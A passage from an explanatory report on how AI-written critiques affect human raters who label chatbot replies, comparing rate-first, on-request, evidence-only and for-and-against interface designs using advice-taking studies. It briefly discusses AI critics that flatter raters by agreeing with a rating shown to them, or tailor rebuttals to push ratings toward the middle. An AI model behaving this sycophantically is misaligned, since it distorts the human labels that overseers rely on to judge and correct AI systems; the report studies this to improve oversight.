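People who got the comparisons after choosing also felt less competent and less free than people who saw a similar comparison beforehand. A rater who gets a rebuttal to each of 300 ratings might start choosing ratings to avoid further rebuttals.

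Personal rebuttals could also distort a whole dataset. Suppose the critic reads each rater's first rating of the loan reply and argues against it. It tells those who gave a 6 that the mother may lend the money in ignorance, and those who gave a 3 that the reply respects the brother's confidence. Both groups move toward the middle, and the dataset understates how much they really disagree. The Hong Kong chatbot pushed people toward the middle in a similar way.

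A critic that is shown the rating may also agree with it by default. Everett and colleagues instructed their AI to analyze each case independently before considering the physician's answers. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list still included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases where it was shown them, compared with 3% where it wasn't. A critic shown a rating of 6 might likewise produce reasons for a 6, and the rater would feel that a second judge had confirmed her view.

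*Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* suggests, as an untested idea, that the clinician and the model each record a judgment before seeing the other's. In a rating interface, the developer can generate the critique before the rater opens the item and show every rater the same text. This prevents the model from tailoring the critique to rebut or flatter a particular rater, and it lets the developer compare how different raters respond to the same arguments.

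### Which rating becomes the label

A developer who stores both ratings has to decide which to use. The first is better for finding out what people think or for testing whether a model agrees with them. It largely avoids the inflated scores that GPT-4 got when it was tested against labels made with its help. But the first rating also keeps the rater's oversights, so if she forgot the promise to the brother until the critique reminded her, her first rating is less informed than her second.

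Using the final rating makes more sense when raters often miss facts, as they may in long replies, and the critic is usually accurate about those facts.

Averaging the ratings from before and after the critique halves the critic's influence, whether the critique is good or bad. If the rater moves from 6 to 4 after a verdict of 2, the average of her ratings is 5, which cuts her weight of advice from 0.5 to 0.25. A more selective rule would use the final rating only if the rater can point to a sentence in the user's message or the reply that she had missed or misread. Being reminded of the promise would count, as would an error the critique correctly identified. Deciding to care more about candor would not count, even though people sometimes have good reasons for doing so.

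Whatever the developer chooses, both ratings are worth keeping, because the final ratings alone don't show when a critique corrected a rater's mistake and when it caused one. In an invented example from *When is using AI the rational choice?* (Lehner and Yeo, 2025), clinicians who screen for cancer are right in 80% of cases with an AI and 76.5% without it. The gain of 3.5 points is the net result of the AI correcting the clinician in 11.5% of cases and causing a mistake in 8%.

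First ratings are still an imperfect record of what people would have decided without the AI. A rater who knows a critique is coming may rush the first rating and plan to fix it later. Telling raters that either rating may become the label would give them a reason to take both seriously.

### Separate judgments and a tiebreaker

Berger and colleagues propose that people shouldn't see the AI's advice at all. In their "hybrid confirmation tree", a person and an AI judge the item separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who hasn't seen the AI's advice either, decides between them.

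Suppose that each person is right with probability *p* and the AI with probability *q*, and that their errors are independent. The final answer is right if the first person and the AI are both right, or if only one of them is right and the second person is too:

accuracy = *pq* + *p*(1 − *q*)*p* + (1 − *p*)*qp*

If people are right 70% of the time and the AI 80%, the procedure is right 82.6% of the time (0.56 + 0.098 + 0.168 = 0.826), more often than either the person or the AI alone. It needs a tiebreaker for 38% of items.

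For comparison, suppose the same people see the AI's advice after answering, and that when they disagree with it, they adopt 34% of correct advice and 20% of wrong advice.

| | AI right | AI wrong | All items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Person who answers, then sees the AI's advice | 80% | 56% | 75% |
| Separate judgments with a tiebreaker | 91% | 49% | 83% |

The ten real datasets show the same pattern. The tiebreaker procedure was more accurate than giving people advice in all of them, by an average of 4.45 percentage points, and needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases. It was about 10 points more accurate than advice when the AI was right, but when the AI was wrong it was about 12 points less accurate than advice and about 17 points less accurate than people without any AI. It was more accurate overall because the AI was right 77% of the time. By the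 break-even formula, its advantage over advice would disappear if the AI were wrong in more than about 47% of cases.

People in this procedure don't overrely on the AI because they don't see its answer, but that answer counts as a vote, so some of the AI's mistakes still reach the final result. This happens more often than the formula predicts because people and the AI tend to find the same cases hard. When the first person correctly disagreed with the AI, the second person also disagreed with it only 47% of the time.

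The procedure also needs people who are reasonably good at the task. In three comparisons, all on fake hotel reviews, it did worse than advice with explanations. People working alone were right only 51% of the time on those reviews, so the tiebreakers were little better than chance.

### When nobody knows the right rating

Nobody can assign values to *p* and *q* for moral ratings, so the 4.45-point gain doesn't apply to them. On a seven-point scale, the developer would also have to decide what counts as agreement, such as ratings within one point of each other.

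A more serious problem is that a tiebreaker procedure gives the AI extra power where people are divided. Suppose the only choices are "acceptable" and "unacceptable", and a share *s* of raters hold the same view as the AI. The AI's view becomes the label unless two raters in a row reject it:

chance that the AI's view becomes the label = 1 − (1 − *s*)²

If raters are evenly split on the loan reply, the AI's view becomes the label 75% of the time. Even if only 30% of raters share its view, it becomes the label 51% of the time. This extra weight makes the procedure accurate when the AI is usually right. But on a question where thoughtful people differ, the AI's view would become the label far more often than its support among raters justifies.

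Leaving the AI's vote out of the label only partly solves the problem. Suppose the developer averages the human ratings and uses the AI only to decide which items get a second rater. Only ratings that disagree with the AI are then averaged with a second one. If raters are evenly split between the AI's view and the opposite one, the AI's view would have an average weight of 62.5% in the labels instead of 50%.

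Recording two human ratings for every item before any critique appears would remove this tilt. For 300 replies, that means 600 ratings, compared with about 414 if 38% of the replies needed a tiebreaker. The developer could still show the critiques afterward and store the revised ratings separately, to learn which objections people accept after committing to their own view.

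## Showing a critique only when the rater asks for it

An on-request design hides the critique until the rater asks for it, whereas a rate-first design shows it after she rates each item, even if she found the item easy. Apart from the button in the meal experiment, most of the evidence comes from film trivia, event planning, movie reviews and court cases. In one recent study that did use moral dilemmas, participants said which AI advisor they would consult, but the study recorded no moral ratings.

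### From a button to a selective advisor

In the simplest version, the screen shows the loan reply, the seven rating buttons and a "Show critique" button. The label should be neutral, because a label such as "See what's wrong with this reply" reveals the critique's conclusion even to raters who never press the button.

Another version lists the critique's points as expandable headings. A rater who is unsure only about the mother can open "Effect on the mother" and skip the rest. But a rater may also open only the headings that seem to support the rating they already have in mind.

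A third version shows the button only after the rater has locked in a first rating. The software can then calculate her weight of advice for each critique she opens.

Finally, the software can choose when to show the critique. After the rater gives a first rating, a program estimates whether the critique would improve it, and shows the critique only if so. The rater doesn't ask for the critique, but the aim is still to spare her advice she doesn't need.

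### Fewer critiques, followed more closely

Raters who see fewer critiques have fewer chances to copy a mistake. But they may also follow a critique more closely if they asked for it, and the two effects work against each other:

average influence = share of items on which raters ask × how far a requested critique moves them

Suppose critiques move ratings by 0.3 points on average when the screen always shows them, and raters who have to press a button to see a critique do so on 40% of items. The button reduces the critic's average effect across all items only if requested critiques move ratings by less than 0.75 points on average, since 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3.

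People seem to resist advice they didn't ask for. In a survey and a scenario study, *The contextual effects of advice solicitation on advice outcomes* found that people considered unsolicited advice less useful than solicited advice and were less likely to act on it. Both studies relied on conversations that participants remembered or imagined.

Reactance is the urge to restore a freedom that someone seems to be taking away. Fitzsimons and Lehmann (2004) observed actual choices in *Reactance to Recommendations*. In their first experiment, students compared four granola bars by taste and calories, then read a recommendation they hadn't requested. When a health magazine advised against one of the two best bars, 93% chose it, compared with 71% when the magazine recommended it. Advice from a stranger at a mall taste test made no significant difference. In an experiment with 955 people, *Pushing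 Reactance Theory* (Zhou, Li and Dillard, 2025) found support for reactance as an explanation of how people respond to advice.

However, nobody in the granola experiments asked for advice, so they don't show that asking removes the resistance. The second experiment also gives a reason to expect little reactance from raters. Of the students who believed they might receive the bar they chose, 95% picked the one the magazine had advised against, compared with 44% of those who believed they would get a random bar. A rater who scores a stranger's chatbot reply has no personal stake in the result either, so she may not resist an unrequested critique much.

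There is less evidence that people follow advice more closely when they have requested it. In *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (2025), game-show contestants moved an average of 58% of the way toward the advice they requested, compared with about a third in most experiments on advice. The contestants also asked for advice more often when the stakes were higher, but their estimates barely improved. They may have followed the advice so closely because of the stakes, the difficulty of the questions or the public scrutiny, rather than because they had asked for it.

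### Who asks, and when

In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch, 2025), 200 people planned four events, such as a camping trip, and could ask to see an AI's plan. They asked 81% of the time; 126 people asked every time and 16 never did. People were more likely to ask when they had little confidence in themselves and a lot in the AI. Among those who asked, the less confident also stayed closer to the AI's plan.

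Suppose one rater skims the loan reply, misses the user's promise to her brother, and feels sure of her rating of 6, so she never presses the button. A good critique would have pointed out the promise. Another rater hesitates between 4 and 6, presses the button, and reads the false claim that the chatbot never told the user to speak up. Being unsure also makes her more likely to accept the critique's verdict of 2.

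People may not be good at sensing when they need help. In an experiment in *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024), 336 people judged whether movie reviews were positive or negative. All of them saw an AI's verdict, and two of the three groups could also press a button to see another worker's opinion. Only 34% of one group and 39% of the other ever pressed it during the 20 reviews. In one group, those who used the button pressed it on 51% of the reviews where the AI was wrong and 47% of those where it was right. In the other, the figures were 43% and 37%. They were only slightly more likely to ask when the AI was wrong, and the difference could be due to chance.

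Having the button didn't significantly reduce overreliance, but it made people reject more of the AI's correct verdicts. The button offered a human opinion rather than an AI critique, so the experiment is better evidence about when people ask than about how an AI critique would affect them.

Requests for advice were far more frequent in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026). Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always say they didn't know. The researchers chose questions that their AI nearly always got wrong and randomly assigned who could consult it. In one experiment, when no money was at stake, people with access asked for advice on an average of 5.3 of the 6 questions. In the next experiment, the advice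 appeared automatically.

| No money at stake | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI | "Don't know", no AI | "Don't know", with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on request | 28% | 11% | 32% | 2% |
| Advice shown automatically | 27% | 7% | 35% | 1% |

AI advice lowered people's accuracy by 17 percentage points when they had to ask for it and by 20 when they didn't. These figures come from separate experiments, but they suggest that making people press a button for advice gives little protection when they press it nearly every time. Paying people 10 cents for each correct answer and deducting 10 cents for each wrong one helped somewhat. They asked for advice on 4.5 questions and got 16% right, still well below the 27% for people without AI.

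Moral raters will probably ask less often than that, because they have the whole reply in front of them and don't need to remember a film. But if the critique ends in a verdict, a tired rater on her 200th item may request it to avoid reading the reply. A developer should therefore track request rates over time. If the screen has a "can't decide" option, its use is worth tracking too, since easy access to a verdict might make raters stop admitting doubt.

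### Software that chooses when to show advice

People are poor judges of when they need advice, so some researchers have tried using software to determine when to show it. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, tested this with 1,096 crowdworkers, who each predicted whether 50 defendants would violate the terms of their pretrial release. Everyone made a prediction before seeing any advice. For one group, a program then compared the prediction with a risk algorithm's estimate and showed the estimate only if it was likely to be an improvement. Noti and Chen had trained the program on 6,250 earlier predictions, each labeled by whether the algorithm or the person had come closer to what the defendant did.

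On the 0-to-1 score that Green and Chen used for their court cases, people without advice averaged 0.719. People who always saw the estimate after predicting scored 0.770, and those with the selective program scored 0.781. People who saw the estimate at random times scored only 0.755, so the benefit came from good timing, not just from showing less advice. Another group scored 0.825 when they saw the estimate exactly when it was better than their own prediction, but choosing those cases required knowing the outcome.

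People also followed the advice more closely when they saw it less often, which Noti and Chen call a "scarcity effect". They moved 81% of the way to the estimate when the selective program showed it, compared with 32% when they saw it every time. The program showed the estimate for 37% of predictions, and 0.37 × 0.81 is about 0.30, so its overall influence was roughly the same as in the group that always saw it, though the two groups saw advice on different cases. People moved almost as far, 77% of the way, when the estimate appeared at random times. They apparently follow scarce advice more closely even when its timing doesn't make it more reliable, which would be dangerous with a critic that is often wrong.

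Another benefit of selective advice was that people kept predicting a risk of zero, a value the algorithm never gave. They did so 11% of the time, compared with 10.5% for people without advice, whose zero predictions were more accurate than their others. People who saw the estimate every time almost stopped predicting zero. Raters who see a critique on every item might similarly stop using ratings that the critic rarely gives.

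A selective advisor can also take account of how a person responds to advice. The method in *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings* (2022) offers a recommendation only if it estimates at least a 50% chance that the person will accept it. Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024), in *The Value of AI Advice*, also weigh the person's skill and the time it takes her to deal with advice that contradicts her. Advice is worth offering when

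chance she accepts it × expected gain if she does > cost of her time

They tested their version on real data with simulated responses to the advice.

All of these programs need correct answers to learn from. If a developer used a panel's average rating instead, the program would learn to show critiques mainly to raters who disagree with the panel. The acceptance rule would make this worse by picking out the dissenters who are easiest to persuade. It seems safer to train the program to detect factual slips, such as missing a promise mentioned in the user's message, and to show critiques only for those.

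### Which critic a moral rater might consult

A developer who lets raters choose whether to read a critique could also let them choose among several critics. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (November 2026), 121 people filled in a questionnaire about their values and then read eight everyday moral dilemmas. One was whether to go to a close friend's birthday party or prepare for a presentation at work. Three AI advisors replied to each dilemma, and participants picked the one they would want to ask about a similar decision.

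For someone who cares more about kindness than achievement, the first advisor recommended going to the party because being there shows care for the friend. The second also recommended going, but because it would strengthen her reputation. The third recommended staying home because caring for a friend also means not overextending oneself. People chose the third kind of advisor, which shared their values but recommended the opposite decision, 40% of the time. They chose the first kind, which matched both their values and their decision, 31% of the time, and the second, which matched only their decision, 29% of the time.

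This suggests that a moral rater might consult a critic that challenges her rating if it argues from values she holds. That would be encouraging, since a critic that only agrees with her can't point out what she missed. But an objection based on her own values may also be harder to resist when it is wrong. The study measured which advisor people preferred, not whether its advice was sound or improved anyone's judgment. The researchers also inferred each person's preferred decision from the questionnaire. Someone who values kindness might have stayed home anyway, in which case the advisor that was supposed to disagree with her actually agreed.

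Participants had also read all three replies before they chose, whereas a rater with an on-request button must decide whether to open the critique before reading it. In a later part of the study, participants chose an advisor to consult on new tasks without seeing its advice first, and they did not clearly favor any one advisor. They could also decline to consult any. The third of participants with the strongest value preferences declined 17% of the time, compared with 5% for the third with the weakest. If raters behave the same way, those with the firmest moral priorities will be the least likely to open a critique, whether or not they have read the reply correctly.

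### Measuring the effect when raters choose

Evaluating a button by comparing items on which raters asked for the critique with items on which they didn't can overstate the critique's benefit. In a study by Colombatto and colleagues where people could choose whether to see an AI's plan, those who asked for it covered 55% of the points in a model plan, compared with 27% for those who declined, a difference of 28 percentage points. In a second study, the researchers randomly assigned 300 people to see the AI's plan or not, and the figures were 55.5% and 43.5%, a difference of 12 points.

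The apparent harm also shrank under random assignment. In the study where people could choose whether to see the AI's plan, the researchers had secretly removed a key step from it. That step appeared in 15% of the plans from people who asked and 30% of those from people who declined. With random assignment, and three steps removed, people included 18% of the missing steps if they saw the AI's plan and 25% if they didn't. The materials differed slightly between the studies, but much of both gaps seen when people could choose probably came from differences between people who ask and people who don't.

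Lu and colleagues tried to correct for such differences by pairing 31 people who had requested a second opinion with people who had no button to request one but were similar in age, education and other recorded traits. Overreliance was 47% among the requesters and 61% among their matches. But people who request a second opinion may already doubt the AI more than others of the same age and education, and matching can't correct for a trait that nobody recorded.

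Random availability avoids the problem. The software offers the button on a random half of each rater's items, and the developer compares all the items that had a button with all those that didn't, whether or not the rater pressed it. Suppose every critique is unfavorable, raters ask on 40% of items, and reading a critique lowers their rating by 0.5 points:

| Average rating | Items on which raters would ask (40%) | Other items (60%) | All items |
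|---|---|---|---|
| Button available | 3.5 | 5.5 | 4.7 |
| No button | 4.0 | 5.5 | 4.9 |

Requested and unrequested items differ by 2 points, four times the critique's real effect of 0.5, because raters request critiques of replies they already doubt. Comparing the two rows gives the correct effect of making the critique available, 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 points. The developer can't observe the 4.0, since nobody can ask without a button, but can calculate the 0.5 by dividing 0.2 by the request rate of 0.4.

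That last step assumes that the button has no effect unless the rater presses it. If raters read less carefully because they can ask for a critique, their ratings may change even on items where they never ask. The 0.2 would still be the effect of offering the button, but dividing it by 0.4 would wrongly attribute all of that effect to the critiques raters read.

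## Showing evidence without the AI's verdict

A button reduces how many critiques a rater sees, but each critique she opens may still end in a verdict. Another option is to show only the material behind the verdict, so that she has to reach a rating herself. The best evidence for this design comes from fact-checking, where people judge whether a sentence is true. Only one of the experiments below used moral judgments, and it gave raters a verdict without reasons rather than evidence without a verdict.

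### The parts of a critique

At Google DeepMind, Jain and colleagues built an AI fact-checker that produces its output in separate parts, so researchers can show some and hide others. A critique of a chatbot's reply has similar parts.

| Part | Fact-check of a claim that strawberries are a good source of vitamin C | Critique of the loan reply |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Web quotes on how much vitamin C strawberries contain and how much adults need | The sentences about the Friday deadline and what to do after it |
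| Reasoning | 100 grams of strawberries cover an adult's daily need | The mother's interest in knowing outweighs the brother's confidence |
| Verdict | Accurate | 2 out of 7 |
| Confidence | 95% | 80% |

A rater can check a quote against the reply in seconds. Checking the AI's reasoning takes longer, and part of that reasoning is a judgment about values that she can't look up. If the interface also shows the AI's verdict, she can copy the number without checking either.

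In moral dilemmas, a verdict can be persuasive by itself. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) report figures from the 1,269-person trolley experiment mentioned earlier in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*. Some participants saw only the sentence stating ChatGPT's advice. Of these, 77% thought it right to push the stranger off the bridge when the advice favored the sacrifice, compared with 23% when the advice opposed it. When ChatGPT's arguments were included, the figures were 70% and 27%.

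No group saw the arguments without the advice, so the experiment doesn't show that hiding a verdict would remove a critique's influence. The Hong Kong chatbot shifted moral ratings without stating a verdict.

### Ten versions of a fact-checking screen

Jain and colleagues used 1,918 sentences from replies that Google's Gemini had given to real users. Trained fact-checkers had labeled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the majority of three labels counted as the right answer. For each sentence, the AI searched the web, selected word-for-word quotes, explained what they implied, and gave a verdict. The researchers ran the AI 50 times per sentence and measured its confidence as the share of valid runs that agreed on the verdict.

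Across all sentences, the AI was right 87.7% of the time and individual crowdworkers 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, less often than the crowdworkers. The main results concern these sentences, because they are the ones worth giving to people. *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (2024) proposes a similar division of labor for material such as hate speech, in which AI decides the clear cases and helps people with the rest.

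Ten separate groups, averaging 72 people each, then rated sentences. Everyone could search the web. One group had no AI help, and eight each saw a different selection from the AI's output. The last group saw two outputs with arguments for opposite verdicts, which amounts to a one-round debate. All the groups with AI help saw warnings that the help could be misleading.

| What raters saw | Accuracy, all 280 sentences | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
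|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
| Debate | 64.9% | No clear change | No clear change |

The 45% is an estimate from the other figures in its row. The paper also gives 69.3% for unaided raters in one place, but only 67.3% fits the separate results for right and wrong verdicts.

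Selected evidence was the only kind of help that significantly raised overall accuracy. It helped when the AI's verdict was right and did no measurable harm when the verdict was wrong. Jain and colleagues suggest that the AI sometimes found good sources but drew the wrong conclusion from them, and that raters who saw only the sources could still reach the right one.

Showing reasoning with the verdict improved raters' accuracy most when the AI was right and reduced it most when the AI was wrong, despite the warnings. A verdict with a confidence score also made raters significantly less accurate when the AI was wrong, while a bare verdict had no significant effect. Bare advice had a much stronger effect in the trolley experiment, perhaps because people can't look up the answer to a moral dilemma.

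The debate neither helped nor harmed the raters who were given it. They had at least twice as much text to read as any other group, and they may have ignored it. Jain and colleagues also hadn't trained the AI to argue for both sides, so this is a weak test of debate.

The evidence that reasoning with verdicts misled people is stronger than the evidence that quotes helped them. The researchers compared nine kinds of help with no help. Even if none of them worked, there would be roughly a one-in-ten chance that at least one would look as helpful as the selected evidence did. Overall accuracy was also not significantly higher with selected evidence alone than with reasoning and verdicts added.

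Which version is better depends on how often the AI is wrong. Leaving out the reasoning and verdicts lowered accuracy by about 7 points when the AI was right and raised it by about 19 when the AI was wrong. By the break-even formula, leaving them out raises overall accuracy once the AI is wrong more than about 26% of the time. The AI was wrong on 39.5% of the 280 difficult sentences but on only 12.3% of the full set. Consistent with this, some other versions did better than selected evidence on sentences where the AI was more confident.

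In a further test, raters could earn a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they got at least 80% of their ratings right. Those who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still overrelied on them, while unaided raters became more accurate on the sentences that the AI got wrong (67.1%, up from 61.4%). With the bonus, showing selected evidence no longer had a significant advantage over giving no help (72.4% and 68.9%).

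### When raters gain practice

Jain and colleagues later repeated four of the conditions with the same pool of crowdworkers, who by then had more practice at fact-checking. On the difficult sentences, unaided accuracy had risen from 67.3% to 74.1%. Selected evidence no longer made a significant difference to accuracy, and the AI's full output, including its verdicts and confidence, lowered it to 70.0%.

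Practice may also explain much of the 2-point gain behind the study's best result. When the AI rated the sentences it was confident about and a majority vote of crowdworkers decided the rest, accuracy was 89.3% with unaided crowdworkers and 91.3% with crowdworkers who saw selected evidence. But the group that saw evidence did the task later and included people who had done it before. In the final wave, accuracy was 90.3% without evidence and 90.5% with it.

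Practiced raters may have learned to find good sources themselves, which would make the AI's selection redundant. Alternatively, the better raters may have kept coming back, or the original benefit may have been partly luck. The researchers didn't randomly assign people to get more practice, so the data can't separate these explanations.

Testing only newcomers is therefore not enough for a developer with a standing pool of raters. In the first wave, showing the AI's full output looked harmless on average, and a developer might have kept it for years while it made experienced raters worse. Withholding AI help on a small random share of items would show whether the help still improves ratings, especially if the developer analyzes new and experienced raters separately.

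In moral rating, researchers could plant errors in AI critiques to test whether practice makes raters better at checking them. This would not test whether practice improves the raters' own moral judgments, such as how they weigh a promise against a mother's savings.

### Passages, explanations and attention

An earlier study, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), found a similar trade-off. In it, 80 crowdworkers each judged 20 claims that other people had written to be hard to verify. Some saw ten passages from Wikipedia, while others saw a short ChatGPT explanation that labeled the claim true or false. ChatGPT was right on 78% of the claims.

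| What people saw | Accuracy, ChatGPT right | Accuracy, ChatGPT wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation with verdict | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation with verdict | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for both answers | 73% | 56% |

Overall accuracy was almost the same with passages (73%) as with explanations (74%), but passages took 2.5 minutes per claim, while explanations took only 1 minute. When ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanations did worse than chance. By the break-even formula, passages become the better choice once the AI is wrong about 30% of the time, which is close to the 26% from the DeepMind study. Each group had only 16 people, so the match may be a coincidence.

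Passages also have weaknesses. The search found all the evidence needed to check a claim only 81.5% of the time, and people were less accurate when some of that evidence was missing. People who read passages were also more confident in their wrong answers than people who read explanations.

Adding passages to the explanation didn't significantly help when ChatGPT was wrong, perhaps partly because explanations make people less inclined to look at the evidence. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people decided whether to accept an AI's verdicts on factual claims. Everyone could click to open two source documents per claim. Of those who saw only the verdict and the AI's certainty, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% to 57% of those who also got a written explanation. Designers who want raters to read the evidence should therefore consider hiding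 the AI's reasoning as well as its verdict.

### Results that favor a recommendation

In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025), 35 clinicians decided under time pressure whether simulated injured children needed a blood transfusion or neurosurgery. A display that only summarized the patient's information didn't significantly improve their decisions. When the display also gave a recommendation, which was wrong a quarter of the time, the odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times those without AI support. But the two displays didn't differ significantly, so the study doesn't show that the recommendation caused the improvement.

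The summary mostly repeated what the clinicians were hearing about the patient, while the DeepMind tool added facts from the web. Moral critiques are more like the summary, because they mostly point to text the rater already has. Evidence without a verdict may therefore help moral raters less than it helped fact-checkers, unless moral raters tend to overlook important passages.

People may also learn more when they have to draw the conclusion themselves. *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (Gajos and Mamykina, 2022) asked people which of two meals contained more of a nutrient, such as fat. Some saw only a relevant fact, for example that avocados are a significant source of fat. They chose better than people without help and did better on later questions about the same fact. In a separate experiment, people who saw a recommendation with the fact also chose better, but learned no more than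 people without help. The simulated AI was always right, so neither experiment tested overreliance.

Such learning could be a drawback for a moral rater. If the AI keeps selecting passages about candor, she may start looking for candor in items she rates without its help.

### The loan reply without a rating

A rating screen could highlight three passages: the user's promise to her brother, the Friday deadline the chatbot sets, and its advice to tell the mother if the brother doesn't. Beside the reply, it could list the people affected (the user, her brother and their mother) and the facts in doubt, such as whether the mother would still lend the money if she knew about the lost job. The screen wouldn't show a rating or sort the passages into strengths and weaknesses.

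This makes the original critique's false claim harder to repeat, because no sentence in the reply supports it. The DeepMind tool rejected any quote that did not match its source word for word, and a rating tool could do the same.

An accurate quote can mislead if it leaves out what follows. If the screen quoted only the advice to give the brother until Friday, a rater might conclude that everything depended on him. Highlighting the sentence within the reply, rather than copying it into a separate box, keeps the next sentence in view.

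### How a hidden verdict can show through

Selecting the facts to show in moral rating is itself a moral judgment, because people disagree about which facts matter. In fact-checking, by contrast, people can largely agree on which sources bear on whether a sentence is true.

For example, one screen might list the facts that the brother has no income, that the mother doesn't know this, and that she is about to lend him $2,000. Another might list the facts that the user made a promise, that the brother trusted her with a secret, and that the reply lets him tell their mother himself. Both lists are accurate and neither contains a rating, but the first will probably lead to lower ratings than the second. A developer could measure the difference by randomly assigning raters to one list or the other, as with opposite critiques.

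An AI can also miss the moral question. Xu and colleagues had an AI break difficult questions into smaller ones, some of which people then answered. This did not improve answers to questions about whether an AI was being deceptive. The smaller questions covered the topic of the conversation, such as gardening advice, but not whether anything in it looked suspicious. A tool that broke the loan reply into questions about dates and dollar amounts could likewise leave out the promise.

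Even when the evidence is selected fairly, its wording can reveal the AI's verdict. "The reply waits until Friday to protect the mother" is a criticism, while "The reply sets a deadline of Friday" is not. A heading such as "People harmed" has a similar effect. The order may matter too, since Xu and colleagues found that people favored the first of two AI suggestions even when the second was correct. Numbers can also make a passage more persuasive than it should be. In a study by Warren and colleagues, which removed the names of sources, some participants took statistics as a sign that a source was reliable.

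Hiding the verdict but showing only the evidence for it can also make people more likely to go against the AI when it is right. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) reports this effect in an experiment on house prices, which compared people who saw evidence about only the AI's hidden answer with people who saw evidence about all three possible answers.

As a precaution, designers can have the AI select passages before anyone asks it for a rating, so that it can't choose them to support a number it has already given. The DeepMind researchers instead showed quotes from a run that had reached the AI's final verdict. Those quotes did no measurable harm when the verdict was wrong, but moral passages leave more room for slanted selection.

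A developer can also test how much the selected passages reveal about the AI's hidden rating. One group sees only the user's message and the reply, another also sees the passages, and both guess whether the rating is above or below 4. If 60% of the first group and 85% of the second guess correctly, the passages reveal much about the rating.

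## Presenting considerations for and against

Even when a screen hides the AI's verdict, the passages it selects can lean toward one rating. A for-and-against design tries to offset that lean. One AI lists considerations on both sides and recommends neither, and the rater weighs them. (In a debate, by contrast, two AI advocates each argue to win.)

No experiment below gave moral raters an AI's considerations for both sides and measured overreliance. The experiments that showed people AI material on both sides were about house prices, factual claims, and questions about law, medicine and an invented language. Psychologists have tested whether reasons change moral judgments, but without an AI, so any claim about moral rating has to combine these two kinds of evidence.

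### Two lists for the loan reply

For the reply about the brother's loan, the screen might show these four points:

| In favor of the reply | Against the reply |
|---|---|
| It gives the brother a chance to tell their mother himself | It has the user break her promise if he doesn't |
| It makes sure the mother knows before she lends the money | It may leave the mother uninformed until the day before the loan |

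Suppose the AI repeats the original critique's mistake and writes in the right column that the reply leaves everything to the brother. This contradicts the second point in the left column, and a rater who notices the conflict can settle it by rereading the end of the reply. A one-sided critique would contain no such conflict to alert her. But the same AI writes both columns, so if it overlooks the user's promise, neither column will mention the promise.

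The two objections in the table also conflict. The first implies that the reply is too ready to tell the mother, and the second that it is too slow to tell her. Few people would make both objections, but a rater who counts objections might mark the reply down twice. Grouping the considerations by what is at stake, such as the promise and the mother's savings, would make the conflict easier to see.

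Some moral labeling already includes a step like this. For *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), three annotators chose between two options in each of 100 dilemmas, first from the dilemma alone and then again after reading the consequences of both options.

### Considering the opposite

The psychological case for the design goes back to *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984), which argued that many biased judgments come from failing to consider possibilities that conflict with one's current beliefs. In one experiment, people evaluated new evidence on social issues, which they tend to read as supporting their own side. In another, they tested their impressions of someone's personality. Prompting people to consider the opposite reduced bias more than telling them to be as fair and unbiased as possible.

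Some people were prompted with explicit instructions to consider the opposite, and others with materials that made the opposite possibility more noticeable. A for-and-against list resembles those materials because the AI supplies the other side.

In a study of anchoring by Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer, experts who listed arguments against a number they had been given were less influenced by it. They came up with the arguments themselves, which may work better than reading someone else's. A rating screen could ask the rater for one point against her first impression before it shows the AI's points, though each item would take longer.

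### Miller's Bluster and Prudence

*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) begins its argument for this kind of AI support with two imaginary friends. Bluster always tells you what to do and then explains why. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you evidence for and against it, then does the same for any alternative you propose. Miller thinks most AI decision tools resemble Bluster and should be more like Prudence. He calls Prudence's approach "evaluative AI".

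Miller's example is a tool for diagnosing skin lesions. It narrows seven possible diagnoses to three likely ones without ranking them. The doctor picks one, sees which features of the lesion support it and which count against it, and can then move on to another. Miller distinguishes this from cognitive forcing, which in his view only delays the tool's recommendation. The tool still justifies one answer and offers little information about the others.

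When Miller described the two friends at a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster. But the audience had only heard descriptions, and people who used the forcing designs in the meal experiment found them more complex than the plain ones. Miller expects evaluative AI to take more effort too, and admits that people who ignore explanations may also ignore evidence.

Two of his other qualifications matter more for moral rating. He intends the approach for infrequent decisions that people have time to explore, and accepts that recommendations may work better for decisions made at scale. A rater with 300 replies to score is closer to the second case. He also says that evaluative AI doesn't help determine how much the people affected would care about each outcome. Much of the disagreement about the loan reply is similarly about how much the promise should count, since the facts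 are already on the screen.

### House prices with evidence on every option

Le and colleagues tested Miller's proposal in the house-price experiment mentioned earlier. They asked 302 people how likely each of 12 houses was to have a low, medium or high price. The model's prediction was wrong for half of the houses. One group saw the prediction with the evidence about the predicted price range, another saw the same evidence with the prediction hidden, and a third saw the evidence about all three ranges with no prediction.

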